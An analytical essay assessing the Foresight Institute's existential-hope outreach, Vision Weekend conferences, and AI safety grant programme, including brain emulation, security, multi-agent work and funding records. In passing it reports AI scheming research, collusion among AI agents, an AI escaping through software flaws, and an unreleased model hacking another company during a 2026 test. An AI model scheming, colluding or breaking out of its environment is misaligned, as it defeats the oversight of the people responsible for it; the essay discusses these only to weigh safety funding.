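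The physicist David Deutsch, whose interview was among the first on the new feed, is optimistic for a different reason. He holds that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, given the right knowledge. Joseph Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, credits Pinker with the best empirical defence of the Enlightenment and Deutsch with the best one from first principles. Deutsch's view doesn't account for time, since a problem that is soluble in principle may still kill people before anyone solves it. He has also argued that a true AGI would be a person and that forcing it to obey would therefore be a kind of slavery, a position that conflicts with Aguirre's whole programme.

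Some episodes from early 2026 question the idea of existential hope. SJ Beard, who researches existential risk at Cambridge and wrote a book called *Existential Hope*, warned in February that aiming for a "happy ever after" could be dangerous, and said that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire. Beard also wants decisions about AI to draw on the experience of many kinds of people, and suspects that an AI with compassion and curiosity about human values would be safer than one with a rigid list of rules. In April, Constance Li of the organisation Sentient Futures discussed what AI might do for trillions of animals. Sensors on a farm could monitor animals for their welfare or just to raise production. Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave "value" open, as whatever we care about, so which futures count as good depends on whether we care about animals.

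Anastasia Gamick's episode, also from February, comes closest to showing how a vision could change what people build. Gamick co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up small teams to make useful technology that universities and companies neglect. She starts from a picture of 2075 and works backwards to the research it would require. Her examples include provably safe software and maps of the connections between brain cells, and she would put defensive tools such as biosafety ahead of advancing every field as fast as possible. This approach gives her a list of projects and an order of priority, though a sensible funder might have picked the same projects without thinking about 2075.

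### How soon, and how fast

The writer and investor Ramez Naam gave a different kind of hopeful talk at Foresight's Puerto Rico conference in 2026. In his write-up, *Common AI Narratives are Wrong*, he argues that nobody will monopolise AI. The lead for most capable model had changed 14 times among four companies in the previous twelve months, and the best freely downloadable model of March 2026 nearly matched the best closed model of the previous December. Naam also cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that AI companies created about $14 of value for consumers for every dollar of revenue in mid-2025. They measured value by how much money users would require to give up AI, so the estimate leaves out harm to people who don't use it.

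Naam doubts that AGI has arrived or that superintelligence is near. He explains more of his reasoning in a longer talk, *Two Hours of AI Optimism*, where he describes intelligence as growing with the logarithm of computing power. If a tenfold increase in computing power adds one point of ability, adding three points takes a thousandfold increase. AI could get around this limit by improving itself, but only if each round of improvement produced more intelligence than it used up, and he saw no evidence of that. He also said that AI fails on problems unlike its training data. That claim now looks wrong, because AI systems have since solved open research problems.

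Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence, finding that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Much depends on how much AI software improves when research effort doubles. If the software becomes more than twice as good, each doubling in its quality comes sooner than the last, but if it becomes less than twice as good, progress slows down.

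Ord, who helped to define existential hope, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If no round can take less than a month, only five do. This result makes the most extreme scenario less likely, but a society could still lose control of AI without infinite growth. If ability doubles every round and a round takes a month, an AI becomes about 4,000 times more capable in a year.

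### The Vision Weekends

Naam was speaking at one of Foresight's Vision Weekends. About 300 scientists, founders, funders and activists come to each one for two or three days of short talks, office hours with experts, costume parties, and "unconference" sessions whose topics the participants choose. Foresight awards $10,000 to one project at each weekend.

The Bay Area event of 5–7 December 2025 had one day on how AI could advance other fields and another on how to fund them. According to the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, spoke on "AI & Leviathan", and the neuroscientist David Eagleman asked how AI might make people better humans. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also presented. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2026* invited "the world's most ambitious researchers, builders, and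 accelerationists" (accelerationists want technology to move faster). Its AI talks covered for-profit investment in alignment and the hype around AI in medicine.

Sponsors help pay for these events, and some attach their names to a track. In Puerto Rico, the Foresight Institute listed Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as the sponsor of the track on cypherpunk, a movement that uses cryptography to protect privacy. The genetics company Herasight also sponsored the event and supplied a speaker. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2026* offers sponsors who give $25,000 the chance to "co-create" a track at the 2026 Bay Area event, which sold out.

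Sponsorship can obviously shape what people hear, but it doesn't always make the programme more cheerful. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want), sponsored the AI track at the first London weekend, in 2026. The event announcement listed its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as speaking on scheming. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend United Kingdom 2026* lists the recorded talk as "The Case for AGI Safety Products", and a safety company may have an interest in making that case. In the same programme, Greg Wayne of Google DeepMind spoke on universal AI assistants.

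### Does hope play down the danger?

People use "optimism" to mean either the belief that AI will become very powerful or the belief that things will turn out well, and the two can conflict. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, holds the first belief and is frightened by it. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) notes that the company's newest model at the time sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool, and compares the experience to watching a pile of clothes on a chair begin to move in the dark. Naam is hopeful partly because he expects less from the technology, so if he is wrong about its limits, some of his reassurance no longer holds.

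A clear goal also does not correct errors in the plan. In *Which Future?*, Michael Nielsen (2026) recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They knew exactly what they wanted to build but had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave, and thinking more about the bomb's purpose would not have helped.

Foresight can fairly reply that it never asks people to ignore danger. On its podcast, it promises a much better future only "if we steer it wisely", the guests include Aguirre and Duvenaud, and the institute funds safety research. I would not call that complacent, but the titles and parties do create an optimistic mood, and a listener who hears only Pinker and Naam could conclude that the hard part was over.

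The charge that everyone in the room shares an outlook is harder to answer, because Foresight advertises it. On its page for the 2026 Bay Area event, Foresight writes that "We all share an excitement about what the future might hold", along with a sense of responsibility. A full pass to the London weekend cost £1,900, though Foresight sells some subsidised tickets. It also invites lightning talks from anyone who thinks the AI hype is "overblown". But inviting sceptics of the hype is not the same as inviting an accountant who expects to lose her job to AI, and Beard's advice to consult a broad mix of people applies to these conferences too.

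Psychologists have studied whether hopeful visions change what people do, though in other areas, and their findings offer mixed support for Foresight's case. Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, found that people who expected to succeed tended to do better, while people who enjoyed positive fantasies about success tended to do worse. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers in *Appealing to Fear* and found that frightening messages influence behaviour, especially when they also tell people what they can do about the threat.

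The closest comparison may be a 2024 experiment on climate change by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, who tested 11 approaches on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages did the most to make people share information. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation, which is a little like worldbuilding, increased support for climate policy the most, though the effect was small. None of the approaches got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and building a different kind of AI takes far more work than that task.

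Foresight says that startups, funding and partnerships have come out of its Vision Weekends. This is plausible, but a gathering of 300 founders and investors would produce some of these whatever the talks were about. The online audience looks small. Foresight's Substack announcement of its AI course in April 2025 drew 16 likes, and its other posts between March and July drew seven or fewer. But likes undercount readers, and a few hundred listeners could matter a lot if they run AI laboratories. Foresight could test the idea fairly cheaply by offering the worldbuilding course to a random half of its grant applicants and comparing the projects that the two halves propose.

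## The case for funding neglected approaches to AI safety

Foresight also funds research, and its third position is that money for AI safety should go to approaches that other funders neglect. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) notes that many funders already work on aligning AI systems, and says that Foresight will instead support neurotechnology, automated research, computer security and cooperation. Foresight will not fund "general AI alignment research".

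The usual argument for neglected areas is that funders pick the best projects first, so each extra dollar achieves less. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of total spending, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in a field that gets $10 million a year as in an equally promising field that gets $100 million. That advantage disappears if the smaller field is only a tenth as promising. Other funders may have ignored an area because they expected it to fail, so Foresight needs to show that each of its areas could work before AGI arrives.

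### Budgets and payments

The Foresight Institute launched its AI safety grants in 2023 with three areas. In November 2024 it added a fourth, using AI to automate research and forecasting. The budget has gone up and down since then.

| When | Announced budget per year | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | Neurotechnology, computer security, multi-agent work |
| November 2024 | $1.5–2 million | The same, plus automated research and forecasting |
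| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | The same four |
| Early 2026 (AI Nodes) | About $3 million | Security, private AI, cooperative AI, science and forecasting, neurotechnology, longevity, nanotechnology |
| Call that closed on 31 October 2026 | No total given | Local computing power, coordination and accountability, AI-first science |

The drop to $3 million is a bigger cut for AI safety than it looks. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) excludes projects outside AI safety, but the $3 million in the early 2026 version of the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* also has to cover longevity and nanotechnology, where applicants don't have to meet the AI safety criteria.

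Foresight's tax filings show what it actually paid in grants, rather than what it planned to pay. In 2022, before the programme began, it gave about $109,000, according to Intellispect's *The Foresight Institute*. In 2024 it gave $1,468,345 across all its programmes, according to Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*. That roughly matches what it had announced, although the total includes $10,000 to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which was not for AI safety. The latest filing in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* covers 2024, so outsiders can't yet check whether Foresight gave away close to $5 million in 2025.

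Foresight described its first grant round in an appeal for donations on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. Ten projects had shared $440,000, about 18% of the $2.4 million that Foresight thought they could have used well. Another 12 applications seemed worth supporting but got nothing. They had requested a combined $890,000 to $3.1 million, which brought the total shortfall to between $2.9 million and $5.1 million. A charity asking for money has a reason to make its applicants sound good, so these figures are better evidence of demand for funding than of the projects' quality.

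In the same appeal, Foresight said the programme could fail if the projects turned out worse than expected, or if the chosen areas did not matter for AI safety, in which case even a successful project would achieve little.

### Brains on computers

The area most open to that doubt is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer. The Foresight Institute calls it a promising alternative to misaligned AI, because a human-like intelligence might be easier to understand and align, and could work with AGI or compete against it. A faithful copy of a person would already have human values, which researchers don't know how to write into a machine. This argument assumes that the person has good values and would keep them after gaining the power to make a thousand copies of themselves. But people have far more experience judging one another's character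 than judging an AI's.

Timing is the bigger problem. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress in five species, from the worm *C. elegans* to humans. An emulation requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a model that fits both. Mapping has improved a great deal, with the cost of reconstructing a neuron falling from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm study to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But nobody has recorded every electrical spike from 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

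At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To bring the total down to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. Most of the expense is human labour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites an estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, while checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. AI could do much of that checking, which is a good reason to fund tools for it now.

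*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AI will solve the checking problem but concludes that emulation would still come too late because of physical limits. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing $1–2 billion. The scan destroys the brain, so the team would want to practise on at least one mouse first. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow and helped, the work would take about six months at best and probably more than a year. Researchers also don't know the rules by which connections between neurons change over days, and most existing models leave them out. An emulation without these rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories.

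The first emulations would also be few. The memo estimates that each would need 10,000–40,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, to run at the speed of a human brain, and that the world will have computing power equal to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips each, 1% of that would run 20 emulations, and 20 extra people could hardly hold back an AGI.

Foresight's reply is lo-fi emulation, a cheaper imitation of a person or animal, trained on behaviour and neural recordings instead of a full brain scan. This could arrive much sooner, but it might not meet the definition of an emulation used by Zanichelli and colleagues, which requires a model to produce behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. They call a model that only matches the behaviour a simulation. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it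 would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

A lo-fi emulation would use more information than a diary contains, but it could fail in the same way. The safety argument depends on the copy having human values in situations nobody has seen before, which is where an imitation is least reliable. Ordinary language models also learn by imitating people, and this hasn't made them reliably safe. For lo-fi emulation to do better, neural recordings would have to add information that text and behaviour don't. Researchers could test this in animals by training models with and without the recordings and comparing their predictions in new situations. The test is cheap enough for a Foresight grant, and a negative result would also be useful.

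Human brain emulation before AGI looks very unlikely, and a few $100,000 grants won't change that. But the grants could make brain mapping cheaper, which would help neuroscience whatever happens with AI. They are also unlikely to do harm by giving AI developers new ideas, since by the memo's estimate even $100 million of spending on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

### Security, forecasting and groups of AIs

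The security grants relate more directly to AI risk, because an AI trying to escape, or a thief trying to copy one, usually needs a software flaw to exploit. Past grantees include Gernot Heiser, a leader of the project behind seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel.

A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification, as long as certain assumptions hold. The specification can leave out something important. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must output numbers in ascending order, a program that deletes every number and outputs an empty list meets the specification. The seL4 proof has a precise specification but still assumes that the chip works correctly. A proof can help secure the computer that runs an AI, but it can't show that the AI's advice is safe to follow, because nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for "this AI will not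 harm people".

This work is still worth funding, because a secure computer limits what a badly aligned AI can do. Nobody would have to trust an AI that wrote such proofs, because a small program can check them. People would still have to read the specification carefully, especially if an AI wrote that too.

Security is also less neglected than it was in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates charities for donors such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $439,000 in 2026 for Security Level 5, a project on protecting AI systems from the most capable attackers. Lisa Thiergart of the Security Level 5 Task Force is a past Foresight grantee. Foresight seems to have funded security work early, but an extra dollar from it probably makes less difference now than it did then.

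Foresight hopes automated research and forecasting will help safety researchers keep pace with AI and give decision-makers earlier warnings. The obvious objection is that a tool that designs experiments is just as useful to people making AI more powerful. AI companies also spend far more on such tools than Foresight can, so it is hard to call the tools neglected. Forecasting is the better of the two to fund, because warnings about dangerous capabilities help safety more than they help people build those capabilities.

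Foresight prefers a multipolar world, so its multi-agent grants fund work on collusion, negotiation and conflicting interests among AIs. Researchers may learn little about much more capable systems from small simulations. But groups of AI agents already work together and sometimes misbehave, so researchers can now check their simulations against real cases.

### The October 2026 call

Foresight's latest request for proposals puts computing power first. According to Foresight, five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. Most research projects rent what they use, so a provider can raise the price, expose their data or cut them off. Freely downloadable models are now good enough for serious research, but researchers lack their own hardware. Foresight wants to fund AI clusters that ordinary people could run at home, perhaps covering the cost by selling idle time.

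The risk of open models is that nobody can supervise what people do with them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for signs that a user is planning an attack and close the account. Once people can run the model on their own machines, they can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Foresight concedes that open source and open compute "can be dangerous in some ways", but replies that centralisation has risks too. That is true, but it doesn't show which risk is larger.

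Privately owned hardware probably adds little danger at present, because anyone who wants to misuse an open model can already rent chips to run it. The benefit is also modest. A thousand H100s would be 0.0025% of the 40 million in the memo's estimate, so home clusters won't do much to offset the power of five giant companies. But they would protect their users' privacy and independence, which justifies some small grants. This balance of risk and benefit would change if an open model that fits on a home cluster could help somebody start a pandemic. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, so there might be little time to react.

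The second part of the call covers coordination and accountability, including respect for boundaries between different minds. The Foresight Institute also wants rules for when people should keep control of a decision. It suggests they keep it when human control improves the outcome, when they have a right to it even if that has drawbacks, or when they could never regain it. In other cases, insisting on human approval might produce "oversight theatre", with someone clicking "approve" on decisions they don't understand.

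Foresight's most concrete proposal is AI insurance. If developers had to insure against the harm they cause, insurers would want to inspect their security and would charge careful companies less. Developers would then be scrutinized by insurers as well as by the government and themselves. Foresight admits that the worst harms would be far larger than any insurer could pay for.

Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer that covers at most $10 billion would charge about $10 million, or 1% of the expected harm. One possible remedy on Foresight's list is liability for near misses, which builds on work by Robin Hanson and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. If near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, the company has one every ten years on average. Charging it $10 billion each time would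 cost it an average of $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm.

Insurance would need compulsory incident reports, because nobody knows how common near misses are and a company that faces a $10 billion bill has a strong reason to hide them. Foresight complains that nobody had to file a report when an unreleased model hacked into another company during a test in the summer of 2026.

The last part of the call, on AI-first science, covers brain emulation, nanotechnology, longevity and biostasis (preserving organs or whole people so doctors can revive them later). Foresight presents this as work that a good transition to AI would make possible. The call's criteria include reducing existential risk from AI, but it is hard to see how preserving organs would do that.

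### The AI Nodes

Since late 2025, Foresight has tied its grants to its AI Nodes. The nodes in San Francisco and Berlin opened on 1 April 2026. A partner hub in Cape Town, which Foresight calls an xNode, is a collaboration with the Cape Institute for Safe AI.

Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin Node, describes a weekly day when residents work together and share lunch. Two young researchers dropped in on one of these days, and by the end of lunch people were discussing whether the Node could host their equipment for measuring brain activity at a workshop in July. Royes sees this as an early sign that the format works. However, people who run a building usually judge it favourably, and the first two months produced mainly events.

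Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* says that Foresight will "strongly prioritize" applicants who want to take part in person, either by working at a Node regularly or by visiting for short periods. This preference is in tension with the programme's focus on neglected ideas and decentralisation. A researcher in Nairobi who can't leave her family has a worse chance than an equally good one in Berlin, and San Francisco already had many AI researchers. Foresight responds that people learn from those working near them, and that it will help others start Nodes elsewhere.

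The grants have also become smaller and slower. In 2025 they ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, but the October call typically offers $30,000–100,000. The original programme promised a quick turnaround, but applicants to the October call should expect to wait about three months, which is a long time for a funder that believes AGI may be close.

### Results and fellows

The clearest product of Foresight's funding is the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Foresight says it funded the report, and MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists Foresight as one of three funders, although the first public version credits only the Fieldcrest Foundation. Foresight deserves credit for funding a survey that makes one of its own bets look so difficult.

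Other results are harder to trace. Schroeder de Witt, whose work on secret collusion supports some of Foresight's concerns, is a past grantee, but that doesn't show which of his papers the grant paid for. In Berlin, Aurélien Nicolas is using his grant to develop cryptographic identities for AI agents, so that people can tell which agent did what. On its website, Foresight names its grantees but doesn't report what they found or whether their projects met their goals. The October call requires grantees to release their code, data and results, which should make future projects easier to judge.

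Some grantees have close ties to Foresight. Miller, for example, co-wrote *Gaming the Future* with Duettmann. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and Foresight does send strong proposals to technical advisers, but the ties make published results more important.

Foresight has also run a one-year fellowship since 2017. According to Siviq, it supported more than 40 people in 2024 across all of Foresight's fields, but the filing doesn't give a separate number for AI safety. The three fellows in Foresight's November 2025 newsletter worked on how living things use energy, hydrogen sensors and automated chemistry, so AI safety may be a fairly small part of the fellowship.

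### Who pays for Foresight

Foresight's revenue rose from about $500,000 in 2020 to $3.6 million in 2023 and $9.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. Much of the 2024 increase came from a single non-cash gift of $4.5 million, which made up more than half of that year's donations. Foresight spent $3.7 million in 2024, 39% of it on grants, and ended the year with net assets of $8.9 million. It could therefore have afforded to give away $5 million in 2025, but it would have needed new donors to do so every year.

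Private donors, Protocol Labs, Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital support the Nodes programme. The Existential Hope programme has support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose head, Aguirre, has been a guest on Foresight's podcast. FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2023) lists $1 million for the programme. FLI added $290,000 three months later, partly for another programme, and announced a further $485,000 in July 2026.

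Outside evaluators have grown more supportive of Foresight. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $51,000 for it in 2024 and $175,000 in 2025. In 2026 it recommended $769,000 from Tallinn and $51,000 from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, plus $293,000 that it lists separately. The money is for general support and the fund's list doesn't include reasons, so it isn't clear what the evaluators thought of the safety grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Labenz, who has also been a guest on Foresight's podcast, among that year's twelve evaluators.

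The fund's records also show that some of Foresight's grantees had ample other support. In 2024, Foresight gave $107,110 to FAR AI, a safety research group, and $70,000 to MATS, which trains safety researchers. Together they received about a quarter of Foresight's research grants to US organisations. The same year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $383,000 for FAR AI and $639,000 for MATS. Foresight may have paid for unusual projects that these groups couldn't otherwise have funded, but it would have to publish the grant details to show that.
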